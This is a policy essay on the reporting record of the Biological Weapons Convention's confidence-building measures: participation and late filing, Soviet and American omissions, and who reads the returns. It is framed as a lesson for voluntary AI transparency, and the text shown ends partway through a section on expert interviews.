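# What the Biological Weapons Convention's reporting record suggests about voluntary AI transparency

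## What are the Biological Weapons Convention's confidence-building measures?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the treaty that bans biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, came into force in 1975 and now has 189 states parties, the states bound by it. The convention has no inspectorate. Since 1987 the states parties have instead asked one another for a yearly report on their high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks and a few related matters. Diplomats call these reports confidence-building measures, or CBMs, and the set of forms a state files each year is its CBM return.

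The returns now span almost forty years, long enough to help show what happens when actors with secrets report on themselves and nobody can check what they write or compel them to report. This matters for artificial intelligence because much of what outsiders know about the most advanced AI systems comes from what their developers choose to publish.

### A ban without inspectors

Article I, the Convention's central ban, prohibits states from making, stockpiling or keeping biological agents and toxins if the kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2026). It also prohibits them from having weapons to deliver these agents and toxins.

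The ban therefore depends largely on purpose, which is hard to see from outside. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can grow the same bacterium in the same equipment. An army that wants to protect its soldiers against anthrax needs some anthrax to test its vaccines. Even a government can find it hard to classify its own past work. Between 1948 and 1955, Britain ran trials with live pathogens at sea, off the Bahamas and Scotland. It began them while some of its research still had an offensive motive, but its CBM return lists them under defence because the data were relevant to defence. UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) reprints that return as a model.

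A state that suspects another of violating the treaty can ask for consultations under Article V or ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI. All five permanent members of the Council are parties to the BWC, and any of them can veto an investigation. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the BWC has no international organisation to carry it out. It has a support office in Geneva, which the last review conference enlarged from three staff to four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

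### How the measures came about

States parties review the treaty at a conference roughly every five years. Of the 103 parties at the time, 63 attended the second conference in September 1986, according to *Second Treaty Review Conference calls for measures to strengthen biological weapons ban*. They agreed by consensus to exchange information to prevent or reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and improve cooperation in peaceful biology.

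Rival governments are likely to assume the worst about a high-security laboratory that nobody has explained. If the laboratory's own government has already named it, disclosed who pays for it and described its work, rivals have less to guess at and can ask about specific details when other information does not fit.

The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) lists the four original measures: data on high-security laboratories, reports of unusual outbreaks, encouragement of scientific publication, and promotion of contacts between scientists. Experts from 39 states met in spring 1987 to work out the details. They drew up forms for three of the measures and set a yearly deadline of 15 April. They left unclear who would pay. The UN Secretariat had ruled out using its regular budget, and the states parties never expressly took on the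 cost.

States made the largest changes at the 1991 review conference. They added a section on national biological defence programmes, which are the activities most easily mistaken for weapons work. They also added three measures covering legislation, past offensive and defensive programmes, and vaccine factories. A new cover sheet let a government tick a box if it had nothing to declare or nothing new since its last return. States hoped these changes would bring in more and better returns.

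In 2011 the states parties deleted Form D, on contacts between scientists, and parts of Form B, and revised Forms A and E. They haven't changed the forms since, although changes have been proposed. Russia, for example, wants states to report military biomedical work that they carry out on other countries' territory, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), by Richard Guthrie, who has long chronicled BWC meetings. A working group on strengthening the convention has the CBMs on its agenda. After its August 2026 session, it had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for the 2027 review conference, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an article from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

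### What a return contains

A full return today consists of six lettered forms and the cover sheet, known as Form 0.

| Form | What the state reports |
|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Each laboratory at the highest level of containment (biosafety level 4): its name, owner, address, sources of money, floor area, organisms and work. A state with no such laboratory gives the highest biosafety level it does have. |
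| A, part 2 | Whether it runs biological defence research. If so: aims, funding, the share that goes to contractors, an organisation chart, and the staff and floor area of each main facility. |
| B | Outbreaks of disease, and similar events caused by toxins, that seem to depart from the normal pattern. |
| C | Its policy on publishing biological research. |
| E | Whether it has laws, regulations or other measures on biological weapons, on exports and imports of dangerous organisms and toxins, and on laboratory safety and security. |
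| F | Any offensive or defensive biological programmes since 1 January 1946. |
| G | Every factory that makes vaccines it has licensed for people, and the diseases they cover. |
| 0 | For each form, whether there is nothing to declare or nothing new, with the year of the last declaration. |

The forms differ considerably in how much they leave to the judgement of the official filling them in. Form A, part 1 is close to an inventory. The Australian return that UNODA offers as an example gives the size of each containment unit, including a single 90-square-metre laboratory in Geelong. Form E is mostly a yes-or-no grid, although the guide recommends listing the laws too.

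Form B is much looser. The 2011 conference agreed that no universal standard exists for what counts as a departure from the normal pattern, so each government decides for itself. The official instructions do single out some outbreaks as important to report, including those whose cause is hard to determine, those involving a disease foreign to the region, and those near a declared laboratory. Some governments have used the form to report their own accidents. Britain's entry for 2007 describes an escape of foot and mouth virus from a laboratory in Surrey, which infected 238 animals at eight premises.

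Form F requires the most awkward admissions, and the guide lets each state decide how much detail to give. Britain disclosed in 1992 that during the Second World War it had produced five million cattle cakes laced with anthrax spores for use in retaliation, though it never used them. It amended the form twenty years later, after officials reviewing old files found wartime experiments with other animal diseases, including swine fever and rinderpest, that the first version had left out. A government can therefore file an incomplete return about its own history without meaning to.

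### Filing, publication and the support unit

The official whom the government has named as its national contact point usually assembles the return. Information on outbreaks and vaccines comes from the health ministry, on animal disease from the agriculture ministry, and on defence research from the defence ministry. The UNODA guide suggests bringing the ministries together in January, chasing late replies in early February and having a full draft by mid-March. The return is due on 15 April and covers the previous calendar year. States can still file later, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* page advises that a late return is much better than none.

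Each state can also choose whether to publish its return or restrict it to other states parties, who need a password to read it. Restriction keeps out academics, journalists and campaign groups, who might otherwise do some of the checking that the treaty does not provide for. By mid-August 2025, states had restricted about 65 per cent of the returns they had filed that year, according to the meeting transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

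The returns go to the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a small office in Geneva. Before the 2006 review conference created it, UN disarmament staff bound all the returns, untranslated and unedited, into one document and sent printed copies to the diplomatic missions. The document typically ran to more than 1,000 pages in a mixture of six languages. The staff had no explicit authority to remind a state that had missed the deadline. The ISU sends a notice three months before the deadline, runs the website that holds every return since 1987, trains officials who ask for help and publishes statistics on who has filed. Its mandate does not allow it to analyse the content of the returns or point out when one contradicts itself or the previous year's. That is left to whichever other governments read them.

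### What "politically binding" means

*BWC confidence-building measures*, a 2024 study by Shearer, Potter and colleagues based on interviews with 53 experts, describes the measures as politically binding but not legally obligatory. A politically binding commitment is one that governments agree to at a conference but that has no legal effect between them, so nobody can enforce it as treaty law. The Institut de Droit International (1983), a learned society of international lawyers, defined "purely political commitments" as those that states intend "to be binding solely at the political level". *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* begins with a well-known example, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, sixty pages of undertakings that leaders and other representatives of 35 countries signed without meaning to create legal duties.

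The BWC's ban on weapons is law, and a state that breaks Article I breaks the treaty whether or not it has filed any forms. The request for a return, however, rests on the final declaration of the 1986 conference. The declaration's wording is firm (states parties "are to implement" the measures), and UNODA's guide describes this as a requirement for every state party, though it acknowledges that the requirement does not derive directly from the treaty's text. Later conferences have "urged" and "called upon" states to file, and governments still disagree about whether these statements create a duty to do so.

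In practice, a state that files nothing faces no penalty, though it may lose some standing with other governments. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* notes that such documents "may carry significant moral or political weight". That weight presumably depends on whether anyone notices the missing return and raises it.

### Why a return is not verification

Daniel Feakes, chief of the ISU, which runs the system, told delegates in August 2025 that CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", according to the United Nations transcript. He also said that their designers never meant them as tools for assessing compliance.

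The first half of that sentence can confuse readers because several of the forms have the word "declaration" in their titles. But arms control usually uses the word more strictly, for a statement that a treaty legally requires and that inspectors can then use as a baseline. States must submit such declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Verification means checking a report against evidence that the reporter does not control, such as samples, site visits or satellite images. A CBM return involves no such check. The state chooses which facts to report, and readers cannot tell a careful lie from the truth using the return alone.

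Russia and Iran both told the same meeting that CBMs cannot replace legally binding verification. Switzerland agreed but argued that the two reinforce each other, and that states might later turn some of the forms into binding declarations. According to CBW Events, there is broad agreement that the returns contain too little detail to judge whether a state is complying, but working out what states should know about each other helps prepare for any future verification scheme.

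### Five tests for a reporting system

If returns cannot prove compliance, one can still ask how well they work as reports. The 1996 review conference had already found that participation was not universal and that some returns were neither prompt nor complete. Shearer and colleagues add doubts about accuracy and a dearth of analysis. Together these complaints supply five tests that suit any system in which actors report on themselves:

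- Participation: what share of those asked to report file anything at all for a given period?
- Timeliness: do the reports arrive by the deadline, or at least while the information is still of use?
- Completeness: does each report cover everything it should?
- Accuracy: is what it states true?
- Use by readers: does anyone read the reports, compare them, and ask questions or act as a result?

The tests get harder to apply further down the list. Anyone with the filing dates can measure participation and timeliness. Judging completeness requires some idea of what the report should contain, and judging accuracy requires verification in the strict sense. Use is hard to measure for a different reason: reading leaves few traces, so the best evidence tends to come from asking the readers.

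High participation can also hide how little some returns contain. A cover sheet with every "nothing new" box ticked counts towards participation as much as a return with pages on each laboratory, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit has found that states use that box in different ways. Shorter forms might attract more filers but give readers less information, a trade-off that Guthrie raises and that the states parties have yet to settle.

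In AI, companies do most of the reporting. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A model report, also called a system card or model card, is the document the developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, including serious failures found in testing.

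## How many states file returns, and how many file on time?

Seventeen states filed a return in 1987, the first year of the exchange, when the convention had just over a hundred members. In 2024, 113 of 187 members did. The participation rate has been climbing since 2017 but stayed below half until 2021. Many returns still arrive late, some by several months.

### From 17 returns to 113

The totals up to 2021 come from the BWC Implementation Support Unit's January 2022 table, which lists filings by year for each of the 183 states then party. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from CBW Events. The 2025 figure covers only part of the year and comes from the Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025). Returns are counted by the year states filed them, so the 2024 returns describe what states did in 2023.

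| Year | Returns | States parties | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 | about 103 | 17% |
| 1996 | 52 | 103 to 183 | 28–50% |
| 2003 | 35 | 103 to 183 | 19–34% |
| 2016 | 83 | about 180 | 46% |
| 2021 | 92 | 183 | 50% |
| 2023 | 106 | 183 to 187 | about 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | 187 | 60% |
| 2025, to 12 September | 108 | 189 | 57% |

The lower rates for 1996 and 2003 are based on the number of member states in 2021, and the higher rates are based on the number in 1986. The true rates lie in between.

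The number of returns has risen unevenly. It reached 52 in 1996, then fell for most of the next seven years to a low of 35 in 2003. That was below the total for 1991, even though more states had joined the convention since. Several governments that usually file did not do so in 2003. Australia, Belgium, Brazil and France skipped that year but filed in 2002 and 2004, and Denmark filed nothing from 1998 to 2004.

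After 2003, the number of states filing returns rose in most years, to 58 in 2006 and 71 in 2010. It reached 83 in 2016, when a review conference drew attention to reporting, then fell to 78 in 2017. It has risen ever since, and first passed 100 in 2023.

Shearer and colleagues list low participation among the things that have limited the value of the CBMs, which is fair for most of the record but less so for the last few years. For the first 34 years, most states parties filed nothing in any given year, and three review conferences in a row, in 2006, 2011 and 2016, recognised an "urgent need" for more states to take part. Between 2017 and 2024, the number of returns grew by 35 while the convention gained only about seven members, so new members can explain very little of the rise. The ISU attributes the rise largely to its own outreach. Even so, 74 states filed nothing in the year with the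 most returns.

The 2025 round looked likely to set another record. Feakes, the ISU's chief, told delegates in mid-August that his office had received 102 returns, 14 more than at the same point in 2024, according to the United Nations (2025) transcript. By 12 September it had 108. The ISU posts a running tally for the current year on UNODA's *CBM Report Submissions* (2026) web page.

The ISU's counts have a few oddities. Its table lists the Czech Republic and Slovakia separately for 1987, when they were still one country, so the 17 returns of that year were probably 16. It also has entries for five former Yugoslav republics in 1991, the year Yugoslavia began to break up, which inflates the increase from 29 returns in 1990 to 43 in 1991. For 2017 to 2021, the ISU's paper counts 437 reports, but its yearly totals add up to 417. Perhaps the larger figure counts some states twice, since Feakes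 mentioned that a couple of states file in two languages.

Sources for recent years differ on two points. The ISU's 2025 paper describes the record 113 returns as covering activities in 2024, but Feakes and CBW Events both treat them as the returns filed in 2024, which would cover 2023. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts 190 states parties after the two accessions of 2025, while the UN counts 189. Using SIPRI's number would change the 2025 rate by less than half a percentage point.

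### Late returns

Participation figures count late returns the same as those filed by the 15 April deadline. The record is a good deal weaker when only on-time returns are counted. In 2020, 39 states filed on time, about 21 per cent of those party to the convention. In 2025, 67 did, about 36 per cent of the 188 states then party.

Some of that improvement may be a recovery from 2020, when the deadline fell a few weeks into the Covid-19 pandemic and the health ministries that supply much of the information had more urgent work. The total number of returns for 2020 was still a record at the time, which suggests that the pandemic delayed filings rather than preventing them.

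The share of returns filed on time has also risen. In 2020, 46 per cent met the deadline. In 2025, 62 per cent of the returns received by 12 September had met it, though that figure could only fall as more late returns arrived.

Feakes's figures also show that some returns arrive months late. In 2025 another 35 arrived between the deadline and mid-August, and about six more in the following month. In 2024 the ISU had 88 returns by mid-August and 113 by the end of the year, so 25 states, more than a fifth of those that filed, were at least four months late.

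Late filing matters more for some forms than for others. A list of vaccine factories will probably be nearly as useful in October as in April. Information about unusual outbreaks is more urgent, and the 1986 conference had asked for it "as soon as it is available". Because a return covers the previous calendar year, even one filed on time can describe an outbreak that began more than 15 months earlier. If the state files in September, the delay can be 20 months.

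### Regular filers and occasional ones

Unlike the yearly totals, the ISU's country table shows whether the same states file each time. Its row totals show that returns are distributed very unevenly among states.

| Returns filed, 1987–2021 | Number of states | Share of all returns |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 35 | 47 | 72% |
| 6 to 19 | 38 | 23% |
| 1 to 5 | 46 | 5% |
| None | 52 | 0% |

About a quarter of the states filed almost three-quarters of the 1,905 returns. The 98 states in the bottom two rows of the table, more than half the membership, together filed 97 returns in 35 years. States that joined late had fewer chances to file, which skews the table slightly but cannot account for a gap this wide.

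Nine states filed in all 35 years: Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Slovakia and Switzerland each missed one year.

The group of reliable filers is now much larger than nine, but it does not seem to be growing quickly. The ISU found that 65 states had filed every year from 2017 to 2021. Feakes reported that 63 had filed in each of the six years to 2025, though states could still file for 2025. Filing six years in a row is harder than filing five, so the two groups are probably much the same. If so, most of the recent growth in the number of filers has come from states that used to file occasionally or not at all. Of the 113 states that filed in 2024, about 50 had missed at least one year since 2020 or had not yet filed for 2025.

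Newcomers account for part of this. One state filed for the first time in 2020, and nine did so in 2025 by 15 August. According to Feakes, the number of states that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 by that date. In the country table, only 56 of the 183 parties had never filed by the beginning of 2020. Adding the six states that have joined since gives 62, so the ISU may have counted today's membership throughout. On either count, the number has fallen by more than a third.

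It is less certain that the newcomers will keep filing. Feakes told delegates that the first return is in a way the hardest, and that countries that manage it can continue. But of the 25 states that had filed exactly one return by 2016, 19 filed nothing in the next five years. Three of those 19 (Cameroon, Gabon and Malawi) had filed their only return in 2016, the year of the review conference.

The states that started after that conference have done somewhat better. Five filed for the first time between 2017 and 2020. El Salvador and the Maldives then filed every year up to 2021, and Suriname missed only one year. The Dominican Republic stopped after two returns and Honduras after one. Five states are too few for a firm conclusion, and the much larger group that began after 2021 has had little time to stop filing.

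Having an official in charge does not guarantee a return either. By January 2022, 129 states had told the ISU who their national contact point was, but only 92 had filed a return in 2021. At least 37 states had therefore named someone to prepare the return but did not file one that year.

### Which states are missing

*Patterns in participation* (Minor, 2016), a briefing for the disarmament group Article 36, covers thirteen international forums on weapons between 2010 and 2014, including the BWC. Minor found that lower-income countries were less likely to meet their reporting obligations, attend meetings or speak at them, and that they sent smaller delegations when they did attend. These findings combine all the forums, so they do not show how strongly income affects BWC returns.

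A rough regional breakdown of the ISU's country table shows that all 27 members of the European Union filed a return in 2021. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 12 of 32 states parties filed, and in Africa, 11 of 46. None of the 11 Pacific island parties filed. Of the remaining 67 states, which include Canada, the United States, most of Asia, and the non-EU countries of Europe and the former Soviet Union, 42 filed. Of the 52 states that had never filed by then, 25 were in Africa.

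Those differences are roughly what one would expect if poorer countries found it harder to file, but there are too many exceptions for income to be the whole explanation. Afghanistan, Mali and Mozambique all filed in 2021, Bhutan had filed every year since 2017, and Cuba had missed only the first four years of the exchange. Among richer countries, Monaco and Andorra had never filed, and Iceland had sent nothing since 1994.

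The Middle East and North Africa show the same mixture. Of the 19 parties that the BWC Implementation Support Unit places in the region, 12 had filed in 2025 by mid-September, slightly above the worldwide rate. The unit classes 13 as regular filers, meaning they filed in at least three of the past five years. These include Mauritania and the State of Palestine, neither of which had filed a return by 2021, but not Kuwait or Bahrain, which are far richer than Mauritania.

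Size seems to matter as well as income. Many of the rich states that do not file are very small. So are the Pacific and Caribbean island states, of which only Cuba filed in 2021. A government with few diplomats and no high-security laboratory has few people to fill in the forms and little to report. It is still asked to file under the rules, even if only to tick the boxes for having nothing to declare.

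The headline rate gives every state the same weight, although the returns exist to reduce suspicion and some states attract much more of it than others. A missing return from Monaco probably worries nobody. If states were weighted by how much biological research and defence work they do, the filers would almost certainly make up more than 60 per cent of the total. All five permanent members of the Security Council filed every year from 2004 to 2021, for example, and India has filed every year since 2009.

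Some of the gaps, however, involve countries that other governments would particularly like to know more about. Iran filed every year from 2006 to 2011, only once from 2012 to 2020, and then again in 2021. Pakistan first filed in 2012 and next filed in 2019. North Korea had filed only one return by 2021, in 1990.

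## How complete and truthful are the returns, and who reads them?

The Soviet Union submitted its first return on 13 October 1987, two days before that round's deadline. It was then running a large secret weapons programme, which nobody could have detected from the filing dates, and it kept filing every year while the programme continued.

### What the Soviet Union declared

According to Leitenberg's *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (1996), the 1987 Soviet return listed five Defence Ministry laboratories, in Leningrad, Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Aralsk. At least three of these sites did weapons work. The weapons historian Zilinskas lists institutes in Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk among the main Soviet offensive facilities of the 1980s. The return gave rival governments some correct locations but misrepresented what the sites were for, since the measure covered laboratories that handled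 dangerous organisms for permitted purposes. At the 1986 conference that created the measures, the Soviet ambassador had told the other delegations that his country had no biological weapons and did no research aimed at producing them. Two months later the Politburo was discussing whether to destroy the country's stockpiles.

A second group of laboratories belonged to Biopreparat, which the Communist Party's Central Committee set up in 1973. It was civilian in name and also made ordinary medical products. It had 18 research institutes and about 25,000 employees, and its managers were officers on loan from the military. Leitenberg credits its exposure to the Soviet return of 1989 and to Pasechnik, a scientist who ran one of the institutes and defected to Britain that October, but he does not say what came from each.

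Leitenberg (2014) estimated in testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, that the whole programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, spread across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Seven or eight were reserve plants. Together they could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

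But comparing five declared laboratories with 40 or 50 facilities somewhat exaggerates the dishonesty. The original forms covered only high-security laboratories and those that specialised in work directly related to the convention. There was no form for defence programmes or vaccine factories until 1991, so a state could leave a reserve plant that made civilian products in peacetime off its 1987 return without breaking the instructions. Some such plants might not have to be declared on today's forms either, because Form G still covers only human vaccines and at least one of the Soviet reserve plants belonged to the agriculture ministry.

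The officials who sent the returns may not have known the truth. As late as the end of 1992, the Russian foreign ministry claimed to know nothing about Biopreparat's operations. But Gorbachev did know about the weapons programme, according to the Politburo papers that Leitenberg cites. American and British leaders, ministers and ambassadors pressed him and his foreign minister to close it up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and he repeatedly denied that it existed.

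### What Russia admitted in 1992

In January 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin publicly conceded "a lag in implementing" the convention. Russia's return that year included the new Form F, on past programmes, and declared past offensive work. But according to Leitenberg, American officials complained that it was in some respects a step back from the Soviet return of 1988, and Russia's 1994 return added nothing to the 1992 one.

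Russian officials gave a few more details in September 1992. The deputy foreign minister said the post-war programme had begun in 1946. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, whose committee was supposed to work out how to end it, said that remnants had survived until 1991 but that the country had held no stockpiles, because biological weapons deteriorate in storage. In January 1993 the US government concluded that the programme had included production, weaponisation and stockpiling, and Leitenberg's later account supports that conclusion.

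How much Russia ever admitted is disputed. *Re-evaluating Russia's biological weapons policy, as reflected in the Criminal Code* (2006) re-examines several well-known official statements and finds that, in context, they admitted neither an offensive programme nor a breach of the treaty. Later officials took back whatever Yeltsin's government had conceded. Since Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russians have described the Soviet programme as strictly defensive, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016).

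Leitenberg and Zilinskas had to base their 2012 history of the programme largely on the accounts of former Biopreparat staff. Some had defected, while others stayed in Russia and later wrote memoirs or talked to reporters. Even the managers among them lacked the clearance to know about decisions at the top. Leitenberg also had Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, which researchers obtained in 2006. The evidence is therefore very strong that the programme existed and was huge, but the military's part in it remains less clear. Outsiders also don't know when the programme ended, or whether all of it did. In 2014 the three main Defence Ministry laboratories were still closed to foreign visitors, although Russia had promised access in 1992 and had filed a return every year since.

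### The American projects of 2001

The United States has also filed returns every year, but in 2001 it faced questions about what they had left out. On 4 September that year, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad of the New York Times revealed three secret biodefence projects that the returns had not mentioned. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same without attracting notice, and had used it to make harmless substitutes for anthrax. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to reproduce a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test the American vaccine against it.

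US officials said the work was defensive and the treaty allowed it. Critics replied that Article I permits agents for protective purposes but makes no such exception for weapons designed to deliver them, which made the bomblet the hardest project to defend.

Whether the projects belonged in the returns is a separate question. Form A requires a summary of a defence programme's principal research and details of its main facilities, but not a list of every project. A government could argue that three small projects fell below that threshold, and that describing them would have shown enemies where American defences were weak. The case for declaring them is that the returns are meant to stop rivals from assuming the worst, and few discoveries are more likely to make them do so than a secret copy of a germ bomb. If American intelligence had found the same thing in Russia, Washington would probably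 have treated it as evidence of a weapons programme.

That worry had some history behind it. US spending on biological warfare research grew by more than 500 per cent between 1980 and 1986, and Leitenberg thinks this may have contributed to a Soviet belief that the United States had never given up its biological weapons.

The Soviet omission was far more serious. The Soviet Union hid an arsenal, whereas the United States left out work that it could at least argue was legal. But someone who had only the returns could not have detected either omission.

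### Honest mistakes and half-filled forms

The delegates and independent experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed worried more about deliberate concealment than about any other problem with the quality of returns. Several thought that governments report only what they want to share and are unlikely to volunteer anything incriminating or not already available elsewhere. But the interviewees also described many ways a return can be incomplete or inaccurate without anyone meaning to deceive.

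Some errors arise because governments differ on what counts as biological defence and because key words change meaning in translation. An official who thinks of an army vaccine project as public health will leave it out of Form A in good faith. Other errors occur when a small office has to collect facts from several ministries and has no time to check them. Many national contact points also have no legal authority to demand those facts, as Feakes told delegates in 2025.

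States use the boxes on the cover sheet, Form 0, inconsistently, so a reader cannot be sure what a state meant by a tick. A "nothing new" tick also carries forward any mistake in the earlier return, which may be many years old. Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that even states that fill in the forms properly often start from last year's version and update it. This saves work, but an old omission can easily survive, as one did for twenty years in Britain's account of its wartime research.

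Sometimes it is hard to tell an error from an evasion. Russia made biological weapons a crime in 1993, removed the offence in 1996 and partly restored it in 2003. Form E covers such legislation, yet Russia declared none of the changes under the convention, according to *Re-evaluating Russia's biological weapons policy, as reflected in the Criminal Code*. A criminal code is public, so Russia had little to gain by hiding the changes from other governments. Carelessness seems at least as likely as evasion, although Russia would hardly have wanted to draw attention to removing the offence.

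By 2006, such problems were common enough that the European Union complained about them to that year's review conference. In a paper France submitted on its behalf, the EU said answers were often so inconsistent or incomplete that readers struggled to extract clear information. It attached a study of the returns from 2000 to 2005.

Some returns are incomplete by design. Since 2012 states have discussed a step-by-step approach, which Japan has promoted, where a newcomer files whichever forms it can manage and adds the rest in later years. The idea is sensible, but it makes the participation rate harder to interpret, because a state that files a single form counts as participating. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, states described the approach in 2012 and 2013 as a route towards full returns. It is unclear how many of them have progressed to full returns.

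Even a perfect return would not cover everything of interest. Some experts interviewed by Shearer and colleagues pointed out that scientists can do dangerous work in laboratories below the highest containment level, many of which the forms do not cover. Floor area and staff numbers are also less informative than they were in 1987, because modern methods let a small team do what once took a large plant.

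Having someone contact governments with questions about their returns would help most with all these faults. No formal procedure exists for reviewing a return and raising its gaps with the state that filed it. A blank may therefore mean that a government has nothing to report, doesn't know, or would rather not say, and it can stay blank for years.

### Who reads them

Any government can still question another directly, and in the early years the superpowers did. In July 1988 the United States asked Moscow about a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk and the location of the military institute there. The Soviet government replied in August and corrected the location in December. It also asked for fuller information on every laboratory with a Pentagon contract for biological defence research. The US State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989), a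 cable to the embassy in Moscow, records the next round. American officials asked for more details about Sverdlovsk, proposed exchanging lists of scientific papers from both sides' declared laboratories, and gave a Soviet diplomat a copy of the latest US return.

The system's inventors must have intended something close to this. Each side studied the other's disclosures and asked for more. But the West got its inside account of Biopreparat only when Pasechnik defected, five months after the cable.

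Reading the returns this closely takes staff, and the ISU's mandate doesn't allow it to do so on states' behalf. In August 2025 Switzerland complained that the unit's reports are purely statistical, and backed a proposal to let the unit also compile factual information from the returns. Panama supported the idea but raised the question of cost. Iran wanted the text to rule out open sources, which would prevent the unit from comparing returns with newspapers or scientific journals. The proposal was part of a set of draft recommendations that states were still revising a year later. The draft report had reached its seventh revision by 27 August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

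Language is another obstacle to reading the returns, though a smaller one than it used to be. The ISU does not routinely translate the returns, most of which are in English. Since March 2024 its website has offered optional machine translation among the UN's six official languages, so a Spanish-speaking official should find it much easier to read a return in Russian.

Outsiders can read only a minority of the returns. Shearer and colleagues counted 104 returns for 2023, of which 31 (30 per cent) were public. Those 31 came from about one in six states parties. In 2025 the public share was 35 per cent by mid-August, and Feakes said it is usually around 40 per cent.

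The share of returns made public varies a good deal between groups of states. In 2026, 27 of NATO's 32 members filed and 19 of those returns were public, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*. That public share is about twice the 2025 share for all states, although the council, a Moscow think tank, presents the figures as a criticism of NATO. The council also notes that the United States and Belgium each filed a public version and a restricted one, so a public return may be an edited version.

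Governments can read every return, but few of the officials who prepare them seem to do so regularly. In late 2024 the ISU polled national contact points from about 90 states at a workshop it held in Geneva, and roughly 60 answered.

| How often do you look at other states' returns? | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 29% |
| Hardly ever | 30% |
| Sometimes | 34% |
| Regularly | 7% |

Seven per cent of 60 is about four people. The sample is small and, as Feakes warned, not representative. It could overstate how widely the returns are read, because officials who travel to Geneva for a workshop on the convention are probably keener than their colleagues at home. Or it could understate readership, because the person who compiles a country's return may not be the one who reads everyone else's. In 1989 the American questions came from arms control staff in Washington, and a poll of such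 staff might give quite different results.

The ISU's website also appears to get modest use. By August 2025 it had more than 440 registered users from 126 states, which leaves 63 states parties with no one registered to open restricted returns there. The site had recorded more than 34,000 page views since its launch in March 2024, but that total does not separate reading from uploading.

In the same poll, though, 77 per cent of contact points saw value in discussing the returns collectively. Perhaps they would read more of them if a meeting gave them a reason to.

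### Why file if nobody reads?

Many delegations defend the returns for benefits that depend little on anyone reading them. To fill in the forms, a government has to find out which of its laboratories handle dangerous organisms, who runs them and which laws apply. Delegates told Shearer and colleagues that this had taught them about their own countries' biological research and put them in touch with the people in charge of it. It can also expose gaps in national law. According to CBW Events, collecting the information also brings together ministries that do not normally discuss the convention with each other. Poorer countries can use their returns to show where they need help, which richer countries can consider when deciding whom to help.

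A state gets most of these benefits even if nobody reads its return, but they do less for the original aim of calming other governments' suspicions. A health ministry that discovers an unregistered laboratory makes its own country safer, but a neighbouring government learns of the discovery only if the ministry reports it and the neighbour reads the return.

Supporters of the step-by-step approach also argue that some data are better than none. That is hard to dispute for a small country with one public health laboratory, since its neighbours learn more from a single accurate form than from silence. The argument is weaker for a state with a large defence programme, because a selective return, such as the Soviet one of 1987, can give false comfort.

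### A count for 2025

The convention had 188 states parties at the filing deadline in April 2025. Kiribati became the 189th on 20 May (CBW Events, 2025). The ISU has not given the number of public returns for that year, but 35 per cent of the 102 it had received by mid-August is about 36.

| Group | States | Share of states parties |
|---|---|---|
| All states parties | 189 | 100% |
| Filed by 12 September | 108 | 57% |
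| Filed by the 15 April deadline | 67 | 36% of the 188 then party |
| Filed publicly, by mid-August | about 36 | 19% |

Every state in the last two rows, which count on-time and public returns, is also in the row for states that filed by September, but the number that filed both on time and in public is unknown. Of the 102 states that had filed by mid-August, 67 were on time and 35 were late. If all 36 public returns were on time, 36 states did both. If all 35 late filers made their returns public, only one state did both. If punctuality and openness are unrelated, about 24 states did both, or one state party in eight. All three numbers could be off by one or two, because the ISU rounded its percentage and a few states file twice.

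The ISU's figures also don't show how many of the 108 states completed all six forms, or how many sent only one form or a cover sheet with ticked boxes. The number of states that filed a full, public return on time could be anywhere from zero to about 36.

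## Why do states fail to file, and what has raised the numbers?

Feakes told delegates in August 2025 that states that never file or file irregularly had told his unit little about why, according to the United Nations transcript. The fullest account of the causes comes from interviews with people who work on the convention, and most of their governments do file.

### The Johns Hopkins interviews

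Shearer and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, held 37 interviews with 53 people between May 2023 and January 2024. Thirty-eight of them worked on or with national delegations, and the other 15 were independent experts. The researchers chose people for their expertise and for a spread of regions and political positions, and invited more than 160 individuals and offices in 87 countries. About half the invitations to delegations got no reply. The participants came from 24 countries.

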